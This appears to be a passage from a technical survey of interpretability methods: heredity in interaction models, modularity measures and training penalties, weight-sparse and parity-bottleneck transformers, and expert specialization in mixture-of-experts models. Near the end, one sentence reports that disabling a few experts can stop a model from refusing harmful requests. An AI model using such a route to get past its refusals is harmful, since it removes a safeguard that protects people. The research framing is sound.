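Glinternet predicted slightly better and found more of the true interactions, but only by selecting thousands of terms, most of them false. Strong heredity did not prevent this, because each additional main effect makes many more pairs eligible. Glinternet selected 69 main effects on average, which allow only 2,346 pairs, so some of its models must have been far larger than the rest. An auditor would get a much more useful list from a method that ignores heredity and selects terms strictly.

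The same contrast appeared in data for one of the HIV drugs. The new method selected 24 main effects and four interactions from 69 mutations in 1,005 samples. Its error on new samples was slightly higher than glinternet's, but its models were much smaller and its selections varied less when Echarghaoui and Tibshirani drew different training samples.

### The larger cost of allowing only pairs

On the bicycle data, GAMI-Net's error was 27% higher than XGBoost's, with or without heredity. An ordinary neural network came close to XGBoost, so the use of trees alone doesn't explain the gap. XGBoost and the ordinary network can both use interactions among any number of variables, whereas GAMI-Net can use only pairs, and at most 20 of them. Pruning removed none of the 20, which suggests a few more might have helped.

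Pairwise interactions can capture a good deal. Rentals peaked at around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and an interaction between the hour and the type of day lets a model predict these peaks only on working days. Going from additive splines to GAMI-Net closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap with XGBoost. But if rain reduced the commuting peaks more than other rentals, the model would need a three-way interaction among hour, type of day and weather.

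Hung and colleagues also tested several models on bicycle rentals. The two models limited to pairs had errors of 0.55 and 0.59, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary network and 0.44 for their own method. Their method feeds all the variables from the selected interactions into one shared subnetwork, which can combine any number of them. This probably explains much of its advantage, but it also prevents an auditor from examining each pair separately.

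Limiting interactions to pairs does not always reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net and XGBoost on 20 further regression data sets, and neither was consistently better. GAMI-Net had the lower error on a data set about abalone (2.13 against 2.37), while XGBoost had the lower error on one about Parkinson's disease (1.98 against 3.64).

Data sets with hundreds or thousands of inputs show the same variety. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) set the number of subnetworks in advance and let training choose their inputs. Each subnetwork begins with a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and the weights gradually concentrate on one input, or on two for an interaction. The choice of pairs doesn't depend on the choice of single inputs, so the method imposes no heredity. The table gives the method's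 accuracy in percent with 500 one-input subnetworks alone and with 500 two-input subnetworks added.

| Data set (number of inputs) | Single inputs | With pairs | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, phone sensors (561) | 98.77 | 99.00 | 98.52 | 99.07 |
| ISOLET, spoken letters (617) | 95.80 | 96.45 | 96.63 | 95.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing images (784) | 86.01 | 89.49 | 90.99 | 89.79 |
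| Epsilon (2,000) | 89.27 | 89.31 | 89.70 | 88.36 |
| Guillermo (4,296) | 78.02 | 80.12 | 77.38 | 81.95 |
| Gisette, handwritten 4s and 9s (5,000) | 96.84 | 96.11 | 97.32 | 97.11 |

Pairwise interactions helped most on the clothing images, where they added 3.5 percentage points, but the model was still 1.5 points behind an ordinary network. They didn't really help on Epsilon and Gisette. Logistic regression, which uses only linear effects on the score and no interactions, beat every model in the table on both, with 89.90% on Epsilon and 97.86% on Gisette. Heredity could hardly reduce accuracy on these two data sets, because interactions don't seem necessary for accurate predictions there.

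In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) select interactions of up to three variables. They first fit TabPFN, a large model pretrained on synthetic tables, to a data set, then hide inputs in various combinations to find which interactions TabPFN relies on for each row. They add the most frequent interactions as terms in an explainable boosting machine. No heredity rule limits the selection, although the final model again keeps every main effect.

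On 79 small data sets, this method usually chose better interactions than the quadrant test did. Across budgets of one to eight interactions, its average rank among nine selection methods was 3.52 for regression, compared with 4.64 for the quadrant test. The choice of method mattered most when the budget was small, which is when an auditor has the fewest interactions to check.

With four of these interactions, the boosting machine had an average rank of 2.26 among six models on a collection of regression data sets, ahead of XGBoost (3.30) but behind TabPFN itself (1.63). So on small tables, a model with a few well-chosen interactions can compete with models without that limit. Average ranks do not measure how much the models' errors differ.

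### How far results on tabular data reach

People usually choose the variables in a table, like those in an engineering experiment, because they seem likely to matter. Weak heredity therefore excludes few pairs, 5% in the bicycle model and 8% in the bank model. Learned features would be a much harder test, because weak heredity excludes 98% of the pairs in the earlier example of 10,000 features with 100 active.

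Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model handles rare combinations. Suppose 1% of patients take one drug, 1% independently take another, and the two drugs raise a risk score by 50 points together but have no effect on it alone. If a model's typical error is 20 points, omitting this interaction raises it to only about 20.006. No accuracy test in this literature would detect the change, although the model would be dangerously wrong for one patient in 10,000.

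Equal accuracy would also be harder to interpret for learned features. If GAMI-Net predicts equally well with and without heredity, the excluded pairwise interactions can't have been important, because no subnetwork could compute them. A network that learns its own features might instead keep its accuracy through leakage.

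## Modularity in small networks, measured and trained for

Constraining learned features is supposed to give an auditor separate modules to inspect and a shorter list of interactions. Most experiments on modularity use small networks that classify images, fit formulas or do arithmetic, and none of them imposed heredity. In some, researchers trained the networks normally and then looked for modules. In others, they penalized certain connections or added noise to encourage modules to form.

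### Measuring clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighboring layers if the weight between them is not zero. The line's thickness is the absolute value of that weight. The network is clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with thick lines within them and thin or no lines between them.

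The normalized cut, or n-cut, turns this into a number. For each group Xᵢ, it divides the weight of the lines that leave the group by the total weight attached to the group's neurons, and then adds up the results:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving Xᵢ) / (weight attached to Xᵢ)

Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The lines A–C and B–D have weight 3, and A–D and B–C have weight 1. If the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, the lines between them have a total weight of 2. Each neuron has a total weight of 4, so each group has a total weight of 8, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.25, so on average 25% of a group's weight leads out of it.

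Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for all but tiny networks, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups. With 12 random groups of equal size, about 92% of the weight would run between groups.

A network can also have a low n-cut just because most of its weights are tiny. To check for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again, usually 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

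### What ordinary training produces

The table converts some of their n-cuts into the share of weight that leads out of a group, so lower figures mean more clusterable networks. Pruning here removes the smallest 90% of weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

| Network and task | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
| The same, pruned | 74% | 77% |
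| The same, pruned and trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Fully connected and pruned, random images with random labels | 73% | 76% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 66% | 71% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Before training, between 85% and 87% of the weight in the fully connected networks crossed from one group to another. Training and pruning lowered that share, but most of the weight still crossed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, calls such networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In its experiments with small photographs, five of ten networks were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

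Each of the six large photograph classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the margin was sometimes tiny, as for Inception-V3. An unusually low share of that network's connection weight runs between clusters because its designers built it from parallel branches, and shuffling weights within layers preserves most of this advantage.

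For the row with random labels, Filan and colleagues had a network memorize 3,000 images of random pixels with arbitrary labels. The task has no natural parts, yet the network became about as clusterable as one that recognizes digits. When there were too many images to memorize, the network's clusters were no better than those of its shuffled copies. Clusters seem to form when a network learns something, whether or not what it learns has separable parts, so a cluster may not correspond to a distinct function.

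Two further experiments tested for a link between clusters and tasks. In one, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to report the last digit of their sum. It could devote some neurons to each half and combine the results at the end. After pruning, 71% of the weight led out of a group, compared with 77% in shuffled copies. When both halves always showed the same digit, the gap was only about one percentage point. But with images of clothing, the two versions of the task differed much less.

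The other test mixed digits with images whose vertical lines the network had to count. The clusterability of a network trained on the mixture fell between those of networks trained on each task alone. If separate groups of neurons had handled digits and lines, it should have been higher than both.

### Modules that cut across neurons

A graph of neurons can't reveal modules that share neurons. Saha and colleagues therefore define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before it:

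- **Unit-level modularity:** two functions use different sets of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** two functions use different sets of directions in activation space after a rotation of its axes.
- **Linear modularity:** the same, but the new axes may also be stretched or tilted toward one another, within a limit.

They tested these definitions on small recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to choose the stronger of two stimuli. One network's separation score was 0.00 for neurons, 0.37 for rotated directions, and 0.47 when the axes could also tilt.

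That network used tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and +1. A similar network with softplus units, whose outputs can keep growing, already scored 0.59 for neurons, so the choice of unit affects whether an auditor can find modules by looking at neurons. The softplus network scored 0.73 for rotated directions but only 0.70 when the axes could tilt. The second search includes every solution of the first, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best division.

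Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions for content and style in image models. In one model, they compared the images most similar to an original image in the style directions with those most similar to it in the content directions. The style matches shared the original's style 16 times as often as the content matches did. The ratio was only 1.1 when style and content each had to be a set of neurons. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models.

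These last results are weaker evidence of modularity, because the researchers did not test what the model could still do with either part disabled. The results show that one can read style and content from different directions, but not that the model processes them separately.

The method also requires someone to name two functions and collect examples of each before the search begins. An auditor who suspects a lender's model uses ethnicity could search for directions that carry it, but the method would not reveal a function nobody had thought of. Saha and colleagues have not yet extended it to more than two functions at a time.

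### Penalizing connections between groups

If ordinary training leaves most of the weight crossing between groups, one remedy is to penalize that weight during training. The n-cut is awkward to optimize, but the normalized Laplacian, a matrix derived from the graph, has eigenvalues close to zero when the graph is nearly split into separate groups. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues to the training loss of a small digit classifier and trained ten networks in each condition.

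| Training | Weight leading out of groups | The same, shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 74% | 68% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 59% | 62% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| With penalty, pruned | 46% | 53% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty made the networks more clusterable without reducing accuracy. But their shuffled copies were even more clusterable, so the penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights and not their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement also improved, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Filan and colleagues describe this as little loss in accuracy, although the number of errors increased by more than half.

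Another method worked better and needed much less computation. Before training, it gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. Training was then as usual, with no penalty. In a pruned digit classifier, only 48% of the weight led out of a group, compared with 77% in shuffled copies, and accuracy did not fall. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

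Golechha and colleagues push the separation much further. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into groups and define clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

and they reward a high C during training. With four equal groups, random weights give a C of about 25%. A small language model, Pythia-70m, started at 24% and reached 97% after two passes through the fine-tuning data. The groups were arbitrary blocks of neighboring neurons, since a more careful initial grouping made no lasting difference. Training can evidently build modules almost anywhere a researcher chooses to put them.

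Groups can still influence one another when C is 97%, because C uses squared weights, which understates the effect of small ones. If all incoming signals are equally strong and uncorrelated, a typical neuron in this model receives signals from other groups at about 19% of the strength of those from its own group (the square root of 3.4/96.6). A later layer could amplify the signals from other groups.

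The one clear benefit of the modules was that the network needed fewer parameters to recognize each class of image. For each class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the network could do without. The circuit that remained had 61% more parameters on average in an ordinary network than in a modular one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, too few for their deletion to explain the difference, so the network must have reorganized its computation.

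The modules did not specialize more than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues tested each group by running the network with only that group switched on, then with only that group switched off. In the modular image classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialized in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any groups specialized in either version, and the modular version gave worse answers.

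The paper first appeared as *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*. The revised version drops that claim and concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits.

### Penalizing long connections

In a brain, a long connection between neurons takes up space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspect that this is one reason why brains are modular, and their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives artificial networks a similar cost. It assigns every neuron a position on a plane, with each layer forming a row, and minimizes

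prediction error + λ Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

plus a small penalty on the neurons' constant terms. In their experiments with formulas, a connection straight up to the next row had a length of 0.1, and one across the full width of the row had a length of 2.1. The penalty therefore shrinks all weights, like the lasso, but shrinks those on long connections much more.

Gradual training can get stuck when two neurons that work together start far apart. Every 200 steps, the algorithm swaps the neurons with the largest total weights with others in the same row if that shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so a swap doesn't change the network's output.

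In one test, the network had four inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The trained network split visibly into two parts, one connecting x₂ and x₄ to the first output and the other connecting x₁ and x₃ to the second, even though the algorithm was given no information about which inputs belonged together.

Another test used the formula

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

All four inputs interact here, but one can compute the result in small steps: two differences, their squares, a sum and a square root. A function is compositionally sparse if it breaks down into steps that each use only a few quantities. The network learned part of this structure, since a single active neuron in one layer closely tracked the sum under the square root.

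The loss of accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and it stayed at 100% on three simpler classification and arithmetic tasks. On the three formula tasks, the prediction error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11 but remained small in absolute terms.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) used a digit classifier to test whether the method helps with automated inspection, which readable diagrams of small networks don't show. An automated search looked for two circuits, one that detects circles (which distinguish an 8 from a 3) and one that detects straight lines. The table compares networks trained with the full modular method, with a plain L1 penalty (which shrinks weights regardless of connection length), and with no penalty. The mismatch is the difference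 between the circuit's output and the whole network's.

| Training | Mismatch, circles | Mismatch, lines | Connections absent from the circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Plain L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

Nainani concludes that modular training significantly improves circuit discovery. But most of the improvement in the mismatch comes from the plain penalty, which doesn't encourage modules. For straight lines, the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. Modular training made the search less than 1% faster than the plain penalty did, and its swaps raised training memory by about half. The clearest gain is in size, since the circle circuit had about a third as many connections as under the plain penalty. Nainani trained only one network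 of each type, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Nainani also suggests that a network with few connections might encode several unrelated meanings in each remaining neuron. The diagram would be simpler, but each neuron would be harder to interpret.

### Noise that makes mixing costly

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes a way to get modules without choosing groups or positions in advance. The researchers trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The ideal network has four separate channels, but an ordinary network usually mixes the inputs in early layers and separates them again in later ones.

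During training, they added noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, so the noise was equally strong in all neurons, the network stayed mixed. When α was 1 or 2, so more active neurons were noisier, four separate channels appeared.

The mathematics explains why equal noise fails. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

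σ² Σ (outgoing weight)² × |h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum covers every connection from a hidden neuron to an output. If α is 0, the last factor disappears. What remains is the ordinary L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, and rotating the hidden layer's axes doesn't change it. Mixing therefore costs nothing.

An invented example shows how α = 1 can change this. Two independent signals are each 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the network must reproduce both. One solution gives each signal its own hidden neuron. Another uses the neurons (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and recovers the signals at the output. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 either way, so the L2 penalty is the same. But the average total activity is 0.20 in the separate version and 0.27 in the mixed one, because a single signal activates both mixed neurons. With α = 1, the noise penalty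 is therefore about a third larger in the mixed version.

Squaring the activities instead (α = 2) gives 0.20 for both versions. This agrees with the experiments, in which a purely linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2. Qian and colleagues find that ReLU units work well because their activity can keep growing, and that tanh units don't work well. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks fit this pattern, since the softplus network had neuron-level modules and the tanh network did not.

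Stronger noise made the channels more distinct but the predictions less accurate. Qian and colleagues therefore also derived a penalty, based on the same product of squared weights and activity, that has a similar effect without noise.

A more serious limitation is that the training data needed for modules to emerge grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If each additional part multiplied the requirement by five, a task with 12 parts would need almost 400,000 times as much data as one with four. Networks that were modular from the start handled noise and inputs outside the range of their training data better. Modularity therefore seems to help, but the penalty is an inefficient way to find modules in a complicated task.

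### Whether separate wiring means separate functions

*Clusterability* is a property of a network's weights, but an auditor wants a network whose parts do different jobs, a property that *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* calls local specialization. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to networks trained by trial and error. It makes a similar distinction between structural and functional modules, and uses separate methods to find the functional ones.

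A network's wiring matched its functions in the experiments of Qian and colleagues and in Liu and colleagues' test with two outputs, but not in two other studies. Golechha and colleagues found nearly separate wiring with no additional specialization, and Saha and colleagues found separate functions in a network whose neurons showed no separation.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Qian and colleagues built theirs from four unrelated functions, so there was a correct division, and the penalty let training find it. Recognizing photographs or answering chemistry questions has no obvious division into four parts, and Golechha and colleagues fixed the groups before training. They suggest that their modules may be at the wrong level of detail and that future work should detect subtasks automatically.

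Even visible modules may not be separable. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. The connections formed three distinct branches, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but losing one of three voters who agree would not change the result of an ordinary vote. An auditor could study how each branch represents the numbers, but would have to study all three together to predict the answer.

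The right way to group neurons also depends on what an auditor wants to know. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.) compared methods that group neurons by upstream information, about the inputs, with methods that use downstream information, about the outputs. Methods of the same kind usually agreed with each other, but the two kinds agreed little. In the lender's network, neurons that respond to an applicant's address might form one upstream group but belong to several downstream groups. An auditor checking whether the network uses postcodes would want the upstream grouping, while one investigating why scores fall would want the downstream grouping.

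The evidence supports using structure in the weights to decide where to look, but an auditor has to disable the proposed modules and measure the effects before relying on them. The auditor also has to run the same test on an ordinary network, as the truck detector example shows.

### How these methods differ from heredity

The training methods above restrict how a network computes its output, whereas a heredity rule on the inputs restricts which function it may compute. In Qian and colleagues' task, for example, the mixed network and the one with four channels compute the same four functions, each with one main effect and no interactions. Heredity permits both networks and does not steer training toward the one that is easier to inspect.

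Addition modulo 59 shows the reverse. Knowing one of the two numbers leaves all 59 answers equally likely, so neither number has a main effect on the probability of any answer. If the two numbers are the variables, heredity would forbid their interaction, and the answer depends entirely on that interaction. The distance penalty allows it because the penalty depends only on the sizes and lengths of connections, and the network learned the task perfectly. For tasks like this one, or the calculation with months, a restriction on wiring could make a network tidier and still let it learn the task.

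Filan and colleagues also trained networks to compute 512 polynomials of two inputs at once. One was xy, which has no main effects because both inputs average to zero. The trained networks were still consistently more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and pruning made them more so, presumably because the polynomials share a few terms that the network can compute separately and reuse. A trained network can therefore be modular even when a function it learns violates heredity, as the theory predicts.

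Restrictions on wiring are of limited use for audits because they don't rule out hidden combinations. If the lender's postcode and surname features were in the same module, they could still interact freely, even with no main effects to reveal them. If they were in different modules, the separation would have to continue all the way to the final score. Golechha and colleagues measure clusterability one weight matrix at a time and note that, for modules several layers deep, the groups on the two sides of each layer have to match. Otherwise, the two features could be in different groups in one layer and in the same group in the next, even if every matrix were perfectly clusterable.

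Restrictions on wiring are at least easier to verify. An auditor can compute the n-cut from the weights alone, but needs data from the people the model will be used on to estimate main effects.

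## Sparse and modular language models

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, whose positions are called channels. Attention heads copy information from one token's channels to another's. Small feedforward networks called MLPs then compute new quantities from one token's channels at a time. Researchers have restricted these parts by setting most weights to zero, by letting only a few features be active at once, and by dividing the MLPs into separate experts.

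### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. In the sparsest models, only one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network, in which all weights can be nonzero, and gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training. Each step updates every weight, including those set to zero, so a zero weight can become nonzero again if it is then large enough to be kept.

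Sparse wiring limits interactions directly, because each neuron can combine only the few channels it takes as input. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a very straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse, but says it has a "terrible cost" in training.

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. They gave each node (a neuron, or a channel that some component reads or writes) a switch. Turning the switch off freezes the node at its average value, so it carries no information about the current input. An algorithm then adjusted the switches to reduce both the task's loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was 0.15, which a model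 gets by giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since switching off only their few nodes severely damaged performance.

For a network of a given size, greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. The main obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of frontier models. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

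### Two circuits

One circuit decides whether a string in Python should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP computes two quantities. One, the detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the type, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. The detector sets the weights, so nearly all the weight falls on the opening mark, and the head copies that mark's type. A positive type makes a double mark more likely, and a negative type makes a single mark more likely.

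The components in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. Someone could check all of them by hand.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. But the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and both the complete model and dense models of similar capability made this mistake. Reading the circuit thus revealed the kind of fault an auditor hopes to find. But six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest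 of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance.

Their method might also help explain existing dense models. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model's activations and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark.

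### Whether the circuits match the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

But the search also found circuits for tasks the model does not perform. In sentences that call for "he" or "she" next, Drori looked for a circuit that would instead predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the correct pronouns. Finding a small circuit that performs a task therefore does not prove that the model performs it that way.

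In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. An auditor who relied on such a circuit would predict errors that the model does not make.

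Drori set nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. The problem lies in the search and, as Drori notes, gives little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They deleted a weight from an MLP, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. A rule counted only if it also passed reliably on new text.

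| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, although most nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Among the weights with large effects on predictions, the share with a short explanation rose to about a quarter in the sparse models.

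### Limiting the number of active features

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active, without constraining the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini described a sample of neurons, then used its descriptions to predict where they would be active. Its predictions were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In most of the examples tested, about a dozen neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction.

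Eight active neurons form only 28 pairs, so few interactions within a layer are possible for any one token. Across all inputs, though, the 8,192 neurons can form more than 33 million pairs.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In its parity transformer, a bottleneck before each MLP rewrites the token's channels as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only this sum.

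Loading a large dictionary from memory at every layer would be slow, so the model computes each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a particular set of digits, and is positive if they contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. The name "parity" refers to this rule. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first two digits would be positive, and one that depends on the last two would be negative. Mack and colleagues chose the digits for each coordinate so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

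The features form a hierarchy with two or three levels. The bottleneck scores every top-level feature and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On the next level, it scores only the children of the features it kept, so a child can be active only if one of its parents is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a similar rule, in which "corgi" can be active only if "dog" is. In the parity transformer, however, random patterns chosen before training determine which features are parents and children, so the hierarchy need not follow concepts. Both rules limit which features can be active together, whereas heredity limits which ones can interact.

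The table compares parity transformers with standard models of the same size. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in new text.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 20 billion | 2.808 |
| Standard, 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 2.828 |
| Parity, about 200 million parameters, two levels | 20 billion | 3.158 |
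| Standard, about 200 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 3.135 |

The losses are nearly equal because Mack and colleagues trained the standard models on much less text. The larger parity transformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens as its standard counterpart and took 1.22 times as long per token, so training it took about 8 times as much computing time. The smaller one took about 14 times as much. Weight sparsity increases computing time far more than this.

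Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not obviously limit capability, but the comparison cannot show whether a parity transformer would keep up with a fully trained model. The larger standard model saw only about two tokens per parameter, so it could have improved a great deal with more training.

The active features are a complete list of what enters each MLP, which is the main attraction for an auditor. The list doesn't cover attention, which reads the channels directly. Putting bottlenecks before the attention heads as well gave a similar loss but made the features harder to interpret.

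In three standard tests, Mack and colleagues could change a parity transformer's answer by editing fewer features than they needed with a standard model and a sparse autoencoder. But the autoencoders' features scored better on an automated test of how well short descriptions fit them.

### What experts specialize in

Many large language models already have separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and uses 4 per token.

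An auditor could skip most of a mixture-of-experts model if each expert handled one recognizable subject, such as medicine or mathematics. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether experts are this specialized in gpt-oss-20b and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were a random assortment. In the deepest layer tested in each model, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

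Experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but most have no single subject that a person could name. One expert responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Even an expert that specialized in medicine might occupy several clusters, because the clustering could split medicine into anatomy and diseases. The comparison with 17 is therefore more informative than the comparison with 1.

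Lasy and colleagues give two possible reasons for the mixture. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. Training also usually encourages the router to use all experts equally, so if a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each of them over many experts.

Knowing about this mixture makes the experts easier to describe. RouterInterp gives a language model examples for each of an expert's 45 most predictive features and asks for one description that covers them all. A second language model uses the description to predict whether the router chose the expert for highlighted tokens in new text. The score combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of the router's actual choices of that expert that the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

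| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Features, with RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Always predicting that the router chose the expert would score 0.26. The new descriptions score much higher, but are still too unreliable for an auditor to use in deciding which experts to skip.

Other researchers have found experts that seem to have a clear role. Removing half of a model's experts can leave it nearly as good at writing code, some experts are used more for particular languages, and disabling a few can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish may still process mostly other text. As in small networks trained for modularity, parts that are wired separately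 do not necessarily have separate functions.

### Circuits in ordinary models

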